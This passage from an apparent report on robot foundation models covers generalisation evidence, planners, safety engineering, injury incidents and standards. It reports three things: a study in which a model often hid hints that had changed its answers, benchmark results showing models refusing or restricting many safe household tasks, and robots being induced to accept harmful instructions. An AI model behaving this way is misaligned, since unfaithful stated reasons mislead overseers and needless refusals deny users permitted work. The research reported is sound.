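The claim that π0.7 recombined its skills depends on what was in its training data. After a long search of that data, Physical Intelligence found two of its own episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, and further material in DROID, a public collection of recordings from a Franka research arm. The company says these episodes look quite different from what its robot did. BusinessGhana instead reports one episode of a robot closing an air fryer and one from the public collection.

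The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the arm in the DROID video opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. This is most of the sweet-potato task, with a different object. The article compares this to a familiar problem with language models, which may do well on a test because their training data included very similar questions.

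The objection is sound but limited. A Franka arm has seven joints, and each arm of Physical Intelligence's mobile robot has six, so replaying the recorded joint angles would not have worked. The policy must have adapted the movements to a different robot, object and kitchen. But it may still have copied the general idea of the task, that things go into the drawer. The air fryer example is therefore better evidence that the policy can recombine movements than that it can work out what an unknown appliance is for.

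Ai and colleagues concede that in such a large collection they can't be sure which tasks are new, because a related skill may be present under another label. They reply that "remixing" known skills is the essence of the generalisation they claim. Another of their experiments is better evidence than the air fryer. They trained one version of the policy without the 20% of the data that contained the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. On short, unfamiliar tasks, the version without the varied data did much worse, although both were trained on the same amount of data. If success depended on one or two lucky matches in the data, removing the varied part would be less likely to hurt performance across all the tasks tested.

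### A shirt and two unfamiliar arms

The company also tested π0.7 on folding T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are much larger and heavier than the arms the company had used to record laundry folding. It had data from the UR5e arms doing other tasks, but none of them folding laundry. With subgoal images, the policy succeeded in 80% of attempts.

For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task using the same arms. They averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience, but had never folded a shirt with this robot and got no practice beforehand. Over three attempts each, they succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the task on average, compared with 85.6% for the policy. Thirty attempts can't produce exactly 80.6%, so the count or the scoring must have differed slightly. With so few attempts, the operators' true success rate could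 be anywhere from about 63% to 91%, and most of them would probably have improved by their tenth shirt.

The policy's grasp is more interesting than the tie. On the smaller robot, operators usually tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, the policy gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better. No operator had demonstrated that grasp for folding on this robot, so the policy wasn't simply replaying a recording. It may have combined what it learned about shirts on one robot with what it learned about grasping on the other, which is recombination as defined above. It needed no operator during the task. The result doesn't show that the policy had learned why a vertical grasp was better.

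### Planners that write out their steps

π0.7 got its steps from a coach or from records of coaching. Google DeepMind gets them from a general model trained mainly on text and images. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes two models that work together. The embodied reasoning model, or ER, breaks a request into steps, checks progress and can call tools such as a web search. A VLA carries out each step, and it also writes short notes to itself before it moves. When Google asked a robot to sort laundry by colour, for example, the system first wrote that white clothes belonged in the white bin and the rest in the black one. It then wrote down the next step, picking up a red sweater, and then a detail of the movement, pulling the sweater closer.

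Much of this reasoning is inherited. In another demonstration, the planner looked up the local recycling rules, which no operator had taught it, before the robot sorted rubbish. A later version, described in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 gives robots a sharper brain*, reads a pressure gauge in steps that a person might take in the same order. It zooms in, uses code to work out the proportions of the scale and interprets the result.

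ER 2 followed in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents it as a large advance in understanding video and in directing tools and several robots at once. It can prepare the next step while the robot carries out the current one. But to revise a plan sensibly, a planner must know how far the robot has got. When asked to place a task in one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%, ER 2 chose correctly 57.4% of the time, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*. Guessing would give about 20% if all the bands were equally common. ER 2 was much better at spotting when to stop or finish an action, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second. It may therefore recognise a finished step more reliably than one that is slowly going wrong.

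The same article reports that the humanoid Apollo, using five-fingered hands, unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but succeeded in only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The two steps are equally easy to write down, so the difference must come from perceiving the socket, lining up the thread or controlling the fingers. A better plan in words wouldn't fix any of those.

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced the next version in November, with dexterity and reliability among its main improvements. It still uses separate models for planning and movement (UA.News, *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*). Google reports that success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the previous version in its own laboratory tests. Those results don't show how much of the gain came from better plans. Measuring that would require testing the new planner with the old movement model,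 and the old planner with the new movement model.

### HomeBody and the missing middle layer

Many humanoids have three layers: a slow general model that interprets requests, a VLA (the learned action policy) that turns them into movement commands, and a fast controller that coordinates the body. In September 2026, Huh, Gu and colleagues at Stanford and Caltech tried leaving out the VLA. In *HomeBody*, they connected OpenAI's GPT Astra directly to a library of skills on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The skills include walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of it.

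The robot first explored a kitchen it had never been in, with Astra choosing where it should go and look. Astra then used the camera images, laser scans and joint positions to build a three-dimensional simulation of the room, which served as a memory for things out of view. After that, Astra picked a skill and a target, the skill ran and returned the outcome, and Astra chose again. If a grasp failed, the skill could retry by itself, or Astra could change the next step.

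In one demonstration, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to fetch it and throw out a bad carton. The system used images saved during exploration to find the closed drawer containing the medicine. It opened the drawer with the right hand, gave the medicine to the person and discarded the carton with the left hand. In the other demonstration, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice.

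In this division of labour, the reasoning comes from Astra. A skill for picking things up doesn't include the knowledge that milk goes off or that a forgotten medicine has to be somewhere. Astra supplied that knowledge, and nobody had trained it on this kitchen or taught it a new movement policy for the job. People supplied the skills and decided what each could do, so the robot can't loosen a jar lid if no skill covers it. π0.7, by contrast, adapts movements to new objects but needs to be given the steps of a long task.

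Two filmed tasks can't establish a success rate, and the robot is also slow. The video of it taking an object out of a drawer runs at up to 14 times real speed. *Being-0* (Yuan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier humanoid that used a smaller vision-language model to connect its planner to its skills, because delays and small errors add up when a large model directs the skills itself. Huh's team expects newer general models to make this connector unnecessary. The clearest test would be to replace Astra with a weaker model while keeping the skills and kitchen the same. If the robot then failed at choosing and ordering the steps but grasped objects as well as before, the reasoning would be in the general model.

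### Causes and coincidences

A robot can complete a task for the wrong reason. In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a driving policy that receives images of both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the training recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the policy can learn to brake when the light is on and give little weight to pedestrians. On the road, it won't start braking, because the light comes on only after the brakes are applied. The researchers called this causal confusion, and found that giving a policy more information could make it drive worse.

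A policy trained to imitate people can learn to repeat its last command, which Chuan Wen and colleagues named the copycat problem in 2020. Robot arms are prone to it because their commands rarely change. At 50 commands a second, a 20-second recording of someone picking up a cup and putting it down contains 1,000 gripper commands, which change only twice, once to close and once to open. A policy that always repeated the last command would be right 99.8% of the time but would never pick up the cup.

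Current VLAs show related weaknesses. Developers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which leading policies succeed in over 90% of attempts. In October 2025 Senyu Fei and colleagues published *LIBERO-Plus*, which changes one thing at a time. Modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting posture cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instruction had little effect because the policies tended to ignore it altogether. In *LIBERO-PRO*, published the same month by Xueyang Zhou and colleagues, policies still attempted the same grasp when an irrelevant object replaced the target. Some produced the same movements even when the instruction was gibberish.

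These policies had learned from a narrow set of scenes. If a scene always comes with the same task, a policy can predict the movement from the picture without using the instruction. In 2025, Youguang Xing and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about much larger collections of recordings. They traced such shortcuts to a lack of variety within each set of recordings and large differences between sets, which let a policy recognise which set a picture comes from and guess the task.

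More varied training can weaken these habits. Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to put the rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes and the dishes in the rubbish bin, the reverse of what it had seen in training. It did much better than the two older policies. In another test, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when its recordings showed only food going from the fridge to the microwave. The subgoal images were critical in that test, and they came from an image generator trained on pictures from the web. These results are good evidence that π0.7 can follow instructions against habit, but weaker evidence that it can reason about causes, because it only had to follow the instruction and didn't have to find out what made something happen.

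Supervision can help with causal confusion. If the driving policy fails to brake and the operator takes over, the recording shows a person braking while the light is off, an example the demonstrations lacked. De Haan's team similarly used a small number of expert answers or trial runs to rule out false causes. Takeovers can also introduce new coincidences. If the robot always halts before an operator takes control, every recorded recovery begins from a standstill, and the policy may learn that it has to stop before it can recover.

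### Whether stated reasons control actions

A planner that writes "the milk is past its date, so I will throw it away" appears to give the reason for its action. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it describes what determined the action. They can check this either by seeing whether the movement achieves what the text says, or by changing or removing the text and seeing whether the movement changes.

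Yilin Wu and colleagues ran the first kind of check in 2025 on a VLA that writes a plan before it moves. Even when the plan was correct, the movements sometimes didn't produce the planned outcome, especially in unfamiliar scenes. The researchers then had the policy propose several movements, simulated the result of each, and used a vision-language model to choose the one that best fitted the plan. This improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combined known behaviours. The policy could therefore produce a suitable movement, but writing a plan hadn't reliably led it to choose that movement.

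In the other check, William Chen and colleagues (2025) trained policies to write out their reasoning, then had some of them act without writing it. These policies still did considerably better than ones never trained to reason in words. Learning to produce the text had improved how the network represented the scene, so part of the benefit remained even when the policy didn't write any. Text that helps in this way is useful for training, but an operator shouldn't treat it as a record of how the robot chose its movement.

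In HomeBody, text and action are much more closely linked, because the robot runs whichever skill Astra names. The uncertainty is instead about why Astra named that skill. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but a robot's planner could still have the robot throw out a carton because the person glanced at it, and then give the date as the reason.

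The better test of whether a robot knows why an action is appropriate is to change the reason and keep everything else the same. Suppose the customer who marked a cupboard as off-limits later lifts the ban. A robot that understood the rule would start using the cupboard, while one that had learned to avoid white doors would not. A general model that receives the rule in words could well pass, but a policy trained only on recorded corrections never receives it. (Whether robots recognise dangerous instructions belongs to the discussion of preventing injury.)

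### Generalisation, touch and usefulness

Developers at Physical Intelligence see π0.7 as an early sign of the change that language models went through when they began to combine what they had learned in new ways. Levine, a co-founder of the company, told BusinessGhana that once this happens, abilities grow "more than linearly with the amount of data". The developers' best reply to the charge of hidden training examples is that if someone can talk a robot through a new chore, it matters little whether each movement is new or assembled from old ones. The reversed tasks, the vertical grasp and the missing 20% of the data support their claim about recombination, but the company hasn't shown the same for planning. In its announcement, the company leaves thinking through a task and revising the plan afterwards to future models, and Levine says that a plain request to make toast is still too much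 for the model. Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this, since Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to other developers in a beta programme in October 2026.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, doubts that the current approach can reach human skill. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that companies are recording how hands look when they work but not what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks cites an experiment by the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a woman took roughly four times as long to pick up and light a match after an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips. His argument is about dexterity, but it is relevant to reasoning too. A person who pulls at a stuck drawer can feel whether it is locked, overfull or catching on one side. Each cause calls for a different response, but all three may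 look the same on video.

The developers can answer that π0.7 folds shirts and makes espresso using only camera images, joint positions and text, with no touch readings. Vision evidently suffices for more tasks than many people expected. Brooks's best response is that folding shirts tolerates small errors and that developers choose tasks their robots can do. Apollo's score of 36% at screwing in light bulbs fits his view, because people do that largely by feeling the thread catch, although poor alignment or clumsy fingers could also explain it. Adding touch sensors and training on their signals would test the disagreement. If success at bulbs and stuck drawers then rose sharply while shirt folding stayed the same, Brooks would be right about which knowledge is missing.

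Others think that a useful robot doesn't need to reason like a person. Brooks's own *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the classic statement of this view, argues that robots can act sensibly by responding directly to their surroundings, with no central model of the world. DYNA's robot doesn't need to know what napkins are for to fold 850 of them. Apollo 2 robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5 assembled car components at Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate, according to UA.News, and a buyer can check the parts without knowing how the robot reasons. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, says that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many. A company that needs only one job done can reasonably choose accuracy.

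This position is weak for cases the robot hasn't practised. A factory can keep those rare by controlling what reaches the robot, and a person can deal with the remaining 4%. In a home, someone may buy a metal bowl painted to look like the plastic one, and either the robot or a person then has to know why it can't go in the microwave. If the robot doesn't know, a service that wants to avoid the mistake has to pay an operator to watch for it.

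## Preventing injury when supervision is too slow or fails

An operator watching for a metal bowl has several seconds to act while the robot carries it to the microwave, but may have less than one second when a child runs towards a moving arm.

Suppose somebody walks towards a moving robot at 1.6 metres a second, a speed that machine-safety engineers commonly assume. If sensors on the robot trigger an automatic stop that takes 0.4 seconds in all, the person covers 0.64 metres before the robot stops. A remote operator needs longer because the picture has to reach the operator, who has to notice the danger and press a button, and the command has to travel back before the robot can brake. If this takes 1.5 seconds, the person covers 2.4 metres.

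The robot moves during that time too. The table assumes that it approaches at 1.4 metres a second, NEO's listed walking speed, and brakes steadily. All the times are illustrative.

| | Automatic stop | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before braking | 0.1 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Braking | 0.3 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Distance the person covers | 0.64 m | 2.40 m |
| Distance the robot covers | 0.35 m | 1.89 m |
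| Total | 0.99 m | 4.29 m |

Many kitchens are shorter than 4.3 metres. Slowing the robot doesn't solve the problem, because the person would cover 1.9 metres before the operator's command took effect even if the robot were barely moving.

The calculation also assumes that the operator is looking at the right picture, but in the earlier queue model, a robot sharing its operator with nine others waited an average of two minutes for help. Koch told CBS News that Tau's technicians watch to keep people and robots from getting too close. They can do this when a danger develops slowly, for example by pausing the robot when a child comes into the room. Once somebody is within a metre or two of a moving robot, only equipment on the robot or in the room can react in time.

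### Safeguards that work without the operator

Developers combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, for example, describes a system that checks whether an action is sensible and has low-level collision avoidance. If each of two safeguards misses one danger in 100 and their failures are independent, both miss only one danger in 10,000. But a smear on a camera lens can make both fail at once if they depend on the same camera.

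The most basic safeguard limits the robot's force and speed, so that a collision does little harm even if no sensor detects the person. A simple model treats the body as a spring:

F = v·√(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot

F is the peak force, v the speed of impact and k the stiffness of the body part. The masses are those of the parts that move in the collision. Suppose the moving part of a robot's arm has an effective mass of 4 kilograms and hits a chest with an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. At half a metre a second, the peak force is about 150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15-kilogram object. Doubling the speed doubles the force. If the robot is also carrying a 10-kilogram bag, it has to slow to about 0.3 metres a second to keep the force at about 150 newtons.

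This model applies only to blunt contact with a person who can move away. It doesn't cover a robot holding a knife, which can cut with even a small force, or a hand trapped between the arm and a worktop, where the arm keeps pressing after the impact. Making a robot too weak to hurt anyone would also leave it unable to do many chores.

Separation monitoring tries to prevent the collision. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops when that distance falls below

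S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + b + c + z

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, t_r is the delay before braking, t_s is the braking time and b is the robot's braking distance. The term c allows for how far somebody can reach in before the sensors respond, and z is a margin for measurement error. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people, gives a formula of this kind. With the automatic stop above and 10 centimetres each for c and z, S is about 1.2 metres.

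In a small kitchen, the robot would therefore stop whenever somebody came in. If it instead slowed to 0.2 metres a second and could brake at the same rate, S would shrink to about 45 centimetres, so speed limits and separation monitoring work well together.

The distance is too short if the person moves faster than the formula assumes. A child running at 3 metres a second covers 1.2 metres during a 0.4-second stop. The sensors also have to recognise people who are crouching, partly hidden or under a table. And a robot can't keep its distance from someone while handing them a cup.

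Agility Robotics, an American company, designed its newest humanoid, Digit 5, around this safeguard. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers, while Digit 5 detects people nearby and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. This is Agility's own description, and the company gave no failure rate for the detection.

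Google's models can also stop a robot when a person comes near. Hansen and Xu say that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halted a humanoid and let it resume work only once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers earlier models, warns that their feature for detecting people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". To call a system safety-rated, engineers have to show that dangerous failures of the whole chain, from sensor to brake, are rare enough, and a few successful demonstrations can't show this.

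When a monitor detects a danger, it triggers a protective stop, an automatic halt that is independent of the policy and the operator. The three basic ways to stop a machine are to cut the power at once, to brake it and then cut the power, and to brake it and leave the power on. All three leave the robot motionless, which is unsafe if it has trapped somebody's hand or is resting a hot iron on a shirt.

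A gentler safeguard lets the policy work but overrides any movement that would break a limit. Lui Sha described the general idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller does the work, and a simple one takes over while it can still make the machine safe. Engineers can prove mathematically how the simple controller behaves under stated assumptions, which nobody can yet do for a large VLA in an ordinary kitchen.

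Suppose the simple controller has to keep an arm from crossing a boundary at distance d. It checks every t seconds and can slow the arm at a rate a, so it permits a speed v only if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

If the controller checks every fiftieth of a second, the arm can brake at 2 metres per second squared and the boundary is 25 centimetres away, the arm's speed limit is 0.96 metres a second. If the policy commands 1.5 metres a second, the controller substitutes a slower movement. The proof holds only if these numbers are correct. If a heavy load halves the braking rate and the controller doesn't account for it, an arm moving at 0.96 metres a second needs 48 centimetres to stop and ends up 23 centimetres past the boundary.

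Some companies want the safety software to use more information than this. Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia says in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to communicate often. The extra information could prevent many unnecessary stops, but it also makes the safety software harder to verify. If both systems use the same interpretation of the scene, one mistake can affect both.

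### Dangerous requests and scenes

A robot can obey every limit on force, speed and distance and still put bleach in a drinking glass. The final safeguard therefore checks what an instruction means in a particular scene. *EMBGuard* (2026) includes an example from IS-Bench, a set of 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 hazards. In the example, a robot is told to clean a kitchen sink that has an electric blender in it, and it has to move the blender to the worktop before wiping.

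Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in March 2025, was an early test of this ability, with some questions drawn from hospital injury reports. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% across the whole benchmark without a set of written rules.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, with 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images. From the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. From video, Claude's accuracy was 27% lower and GPT-5's was 40% lower. The researchers also gave models limits such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and asked them to point to suitable objects in an image. The models pointed to an unsuitable object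 in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

Jindal and colleagues also asked models to identify the last moment when a humanoid could have prevented each injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from those of human judges by 0.75 seconds on average. Somebody walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.2 metres in that time. The models tested are now old, but the result is a good reason not to replace separation monitoring with a general model.

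*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) announced a successor, ASIMOV-Agentic. It tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, can tell whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. The announcement includes no scores.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed results from a benchmark of 1,092 tasks with a single picture and 540 with a sequence of frames, all taken from AI-generated videos. The model must choose whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question or go ahead with precautions. In the tasks with sequences, it can also recover from a failure on its own or call a person. An answer counts as completely correct only if the model chooses the right response, identifies any hazard and proposes a workable next step.

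The table compares two leading general models with RoboBrain2.0-7B, a smaller open model made for robots.

| Result | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | RoboBrain2.0-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely correct, single pictures | 56.1% | 55.8% | 19.6% |
| Completely correct, sequences | 61.5% | 57.2% | 9.6% |
| Went ahead with a harmful request, single pictures | 0% | 0.4% | 24.8% |
| Went ahead with a harmful request, sequences | 0% | 1.3% | 83.5% |
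| Restricted a safe task, single pictures | 49.2% | 41.7% | 26.1% |
| Restricted a safe task, sequences | 42.1% | 26.3% | 1.8% |

Claude went ahead with none of the harmful requests, which numbered about 360 as implied by the published percentages. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 0.8%. Its bigger problem was excessive caution, because it refused, asked a needless question or added needless precautions in about half of the safe single-picture tasks. The models were also worse than people at choosing the right kind of response. The majority choice of three human experts, who labelled a sample of the tasks, matched the reference answer more than 90% of the time, compared with about 72% for Claude on the full benchmark.

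In sequences that called for precautions, Astra's proposed handling was inadequate 27.1% of the time even when it had identified the risk and chosen the right response.

Cui and colleagues then trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples. In the sequences, it went ahead with none of the harmful requests, down from 78.5% before training, but it restricted 71.9% of safe tasks, up from 10.5%. It also handed over to people too early, when it could have recovered alone. A company that used it would have fewer dangerous actions, but its operator would have much more work.

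Passing such a test wouldn't make a robot safe. *CAPSafe* (2026), which introduces another benchmark for household and similar robots, cautions that its scores don't account for errors in perception or movement. Researchers have also induced language-driven robots to accept harmful instructions, as the survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) describes. The limits on force, speed and distance therefore have to hold whatever the planner outputs.

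### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

The usual emergency measure is to switch a robot off. A fixed arm can lock its joints first, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so switching it off creates a new danger. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and Michele Silva of the safety-engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told Mint that one that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

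Consider a robot that weighs 80 kilograms and has its centre of mass 90 centimetres above the floor. As it falls, it releases up to

E = mgh = 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 706 joules

That is about nine times the energy of the same robot walking at 1.4 metres a second. If the robot is 1.7 metres tall and topples like a stiff pole, its head lands at about 7 metres a second and can hit someone standing 1.7 metres away, so the 1.2-metre separation distance calculated above would be too short. A robot that folds at the knees and hips would strike a smaller area.

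A protective stop for a humanoid therefore has to leave the balance controller running, as does the halt before a takeover. If the robot can't stand safely, it can sit or lie down under control and then switch off. Digit 5, for example, can sit. The German company Neura Robotics takes a different approach with its 80-kilogram humanoid, 4NE1. The company's founder, David Reger, says that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself.

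Sitting down needs working motors, sensors and a few seconds of power, any of which may be missing in an emergency. A small reserve battery would supply the power if the main battery failed, but it wouldn't help with a broken knee. A wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids most of these problems, though it usually can't climb stairs. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are a bigger risk near people than similar machines on wheels.

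Tau's "safety mode", in which a technician makes the robot lie on the floor, is a controlled descent of this kind. If only a technician can trigger this mode, it can't be used when the technician is busy or the connection fails. The robot also needs enough clear floor to lie on, which it may not have in a narrow bathroom or beside a cot.

Ken Goldberg of Berkeley warned CBS News that humanoids are heavier than they look, and that one trying to get up after a fall may thrash around and hit somebody. "You wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby," he added. A person who tries to pick up a robot could also get pinched by its grippers. A sensible design would keep a fallen robot down until somebody confirmed the area was clear, and would let people release its grippers without putting their fingers between them.

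### When the connection drops

An operator's equipment can fail, as Tau's did in the heat, and so can a home network. A robot therefore needs a plan for losing contact with its operator.

The operator's station can send the robot a short signal several times a second. If the signal stops for, say, half a second, the robot treats the connection as lost. Its next action should depend on who was in control. If the policy was in control, the robot has lost only its backup, so it can finish a simple step and then wait. If the operator was in control, the policy may never have learned the task, which may be why the operator took over.

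Suppose an operator is carrying a pan of hot oil through the robot when the connection drops. Opening the gripper or cutting the power would spill the oil. Freezing is safer for a few seconds, but the motors may overheat, and somebody may walk into the pan. A better sequence has these steps:

1. The robot slows to a halt smoothly, because a sudden stop could make the oil slop over the side.
2. It keeps its balance, holds the pan level and warns people aloud.
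3. If the connection doesn't return within a few seconds, it puts the pan down at a place that the software chose before the robot lifted it.
4. It moves its arms away from the pan, sits down and alerts somebody at home, who can check whether the stove is still on.

When the connection returns, the operator has to go through the takeover steps again, because the robot's posture has changed.

The third step has to work without the network. Some policies already run on the robot itself, such as Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which Parada describes as a model for robots that have to operate without an internet connection. But the robot's software has to check that the chosen place is still clear, since somebody may have left a plastic bag there. A useful rule is that an operator may not use the robot to lift anything dangerous unless the robot has shown that it can put the object down without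 help. Developers can test this by putting cold water in the pan and cutting the connection at random moments.

Other tasks call for different responses:

| Situation when the connection drops | Safer response |
|---|---|
| Wiping a worktop | Stop and lower the arm |
| Climbing stairs | Reach a stable landing if the balance controller can do so, then sit |
| Holding an object that a person has also grasped | Stop pulling, and let go once the person has the weight |
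| Holding a door open for somebody | Keep it open until the person is clear |

The third and fourth responses require the robot to recognize what the person is doing. If it can't, the operator should avoid starting those tasks over an unreliable connection.

### Injuries and near misses

Makers of humanoids told Mint that they knew of no one their robots had seriously hurt or killed. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a serious injury. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* reports that on 12 November 2025, a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang, China, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. Her family said she needed three stitches and lost four teeth.

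An employee was controlling the robot at the time. A museum official said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and mishandled the controls. Local authorities later gave a similar account, according to Yangcheng Evening News's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026). They said staff were rehearsing a show that had not yet opened, and the two sides had since settled. The company that ran the museum identified the robot as a Unitree. The operator was on site and still didn't prevent the injury, which is strong evidence that a person at the controls needs an automatic safeguard as well.

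Other reported injuries are less well documented. Three appear in the OECD's machine-written summaries of press coverage about AI incidents. *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) describes a robot that struck a child in the face in a shopping mall and carried on dancing. *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) describes another robot that collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu. In *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), a robot kicked an engineer while copying human movements in real time. In June 2026, a robot kicked a boy at a show in Xinjiang. His mother said he was not seriously harmed. According to the AI Incident Database, nobody has established the cause.

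There have also been near misses. At a university sports event in Xi'an in April 2026, a dancing humanoid grabbed a student, and staff had to pull it away. She was not injured, according to Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (2026). OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) gives drone signal interference as the reported cause. If that is correct, a robot also has to cope with a connection that is disturbed but not lost. In a Chinese factory, a Unitree H1 hanging from a test frame thrashed until engineers switched it off, according to heise online's *Malfunction*. Because the frame held the robot up, they could cut the power without it falling.

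Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at Figure, has made more serious claims in a lawsuit against the company. He alleges that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He also says that Figure dismissed him after he raised safety concerns. These claims are not court findings. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure calls them false and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

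Most of the injuries happened at shows, where robots made fast movements close to spectators. Barriers or working separation monitoring would probably have prevented them. The cases are weaker evidence about household chores, because several of the robots were dancing or following an operator's commands, and none is known to have been running a VLA. They can't provide an injury rate either, because nobody has published how many hours people spend near humanoids. Barclays estimates that companies deployed 15,000 humanoids in 2025, according to CBS News, but 90% of them went to industrial settings.

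### Which safety standards apply

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes separate safety standards for industrial and service robots. Home humanoids don't fit neatly into either group, because they raise the balance problems that a new industrial standard is meant to address. This was the status of the main standards in June 2026:

| Standard | Subject | Status | Covers homes? |
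|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | In force | No |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively | Committee draft | No |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014 edition in force, final draft of a new edition awaiting approval | Yes |

Part 1 of ISO 10218 excludes service robots and consumer products (ISO, 2025). The 2025 edition was the first major revision since 2011. It absorbed ISO/TS 15066 and added cybersecurity requirements, according to OEM Magazine.

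ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". The draft excludes homes and robots whose travel is controlled solely by an operator. A humanoid that a person drives round a flat would be excluded on both grounds. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, said more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard and hoped to publish it around May 2028 (ZDNet Korea, *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*).

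For household robots, ISO 13482 is the most relevant of the three. ISO says the new edition will cover both personal and commercial service robots and include requirements for physical contact with people. Neither its published summary nor that of ISO 25785-1 mentions learned policies. The standards may still apply to robots that use them, since a force limit can apply whatever software moves the arm, but the summaries give no method for showing that a VLA itself is safe.

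Research has a similar gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity or standards. Until there is an accepted way to certify a learned policy, a manufacturer can treat the policy as untrusted and base its safety case on the simpler systems around it. This works for collisions and excessive force, but for the blender in the sink, the manufacturer still has to rely on a model's judgement, keep the robot away from the task, or have a person check the sink first.

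## Deciding how much autonomy to allow

A company faces the same choice as with the blender in the sink for every chore, and often at several points within one chore.

### One scale or two

On the ten-level scale described earlier, each step towards autonomy takes some control away from a person. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) rejects this trade-off. He puts automation and human control on separate axes, and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both. A lift, for example, is highly automated, but its passengers still think of themselves as operating it.

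A single number can't sum up even a simple robot that loads a dishwasher alone but asks before touching medicine. On the single scale, loading the dishwasher is at about level 7 and touching medicine is at level 5, which describes each decision well enough. But the average, level 6, describes a robot that gives people a limited time to veto its actions, and this robot never does that.

The two-dimensional view includes controls that the scale omits. The householder might exclude the crystal glasses, check a picture of the loaded racks or stop the robot by voice. Each option gives people more control while the robot does as much of the loading. With the medicine, the robot still finds and carries the packet, so automation stays high even though a person has to approve.

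Shneiderman's axes have no units, so two engineers could place the same robot at different points. Any single decision still involves a trade-off between human control and autonomy, because the robot either waits for an answer before picking up the pills or it doesn't. The two-dimensional view is more useful for designing the whole robot, while the ten levels are more useful for deciding who makes a particular choice.

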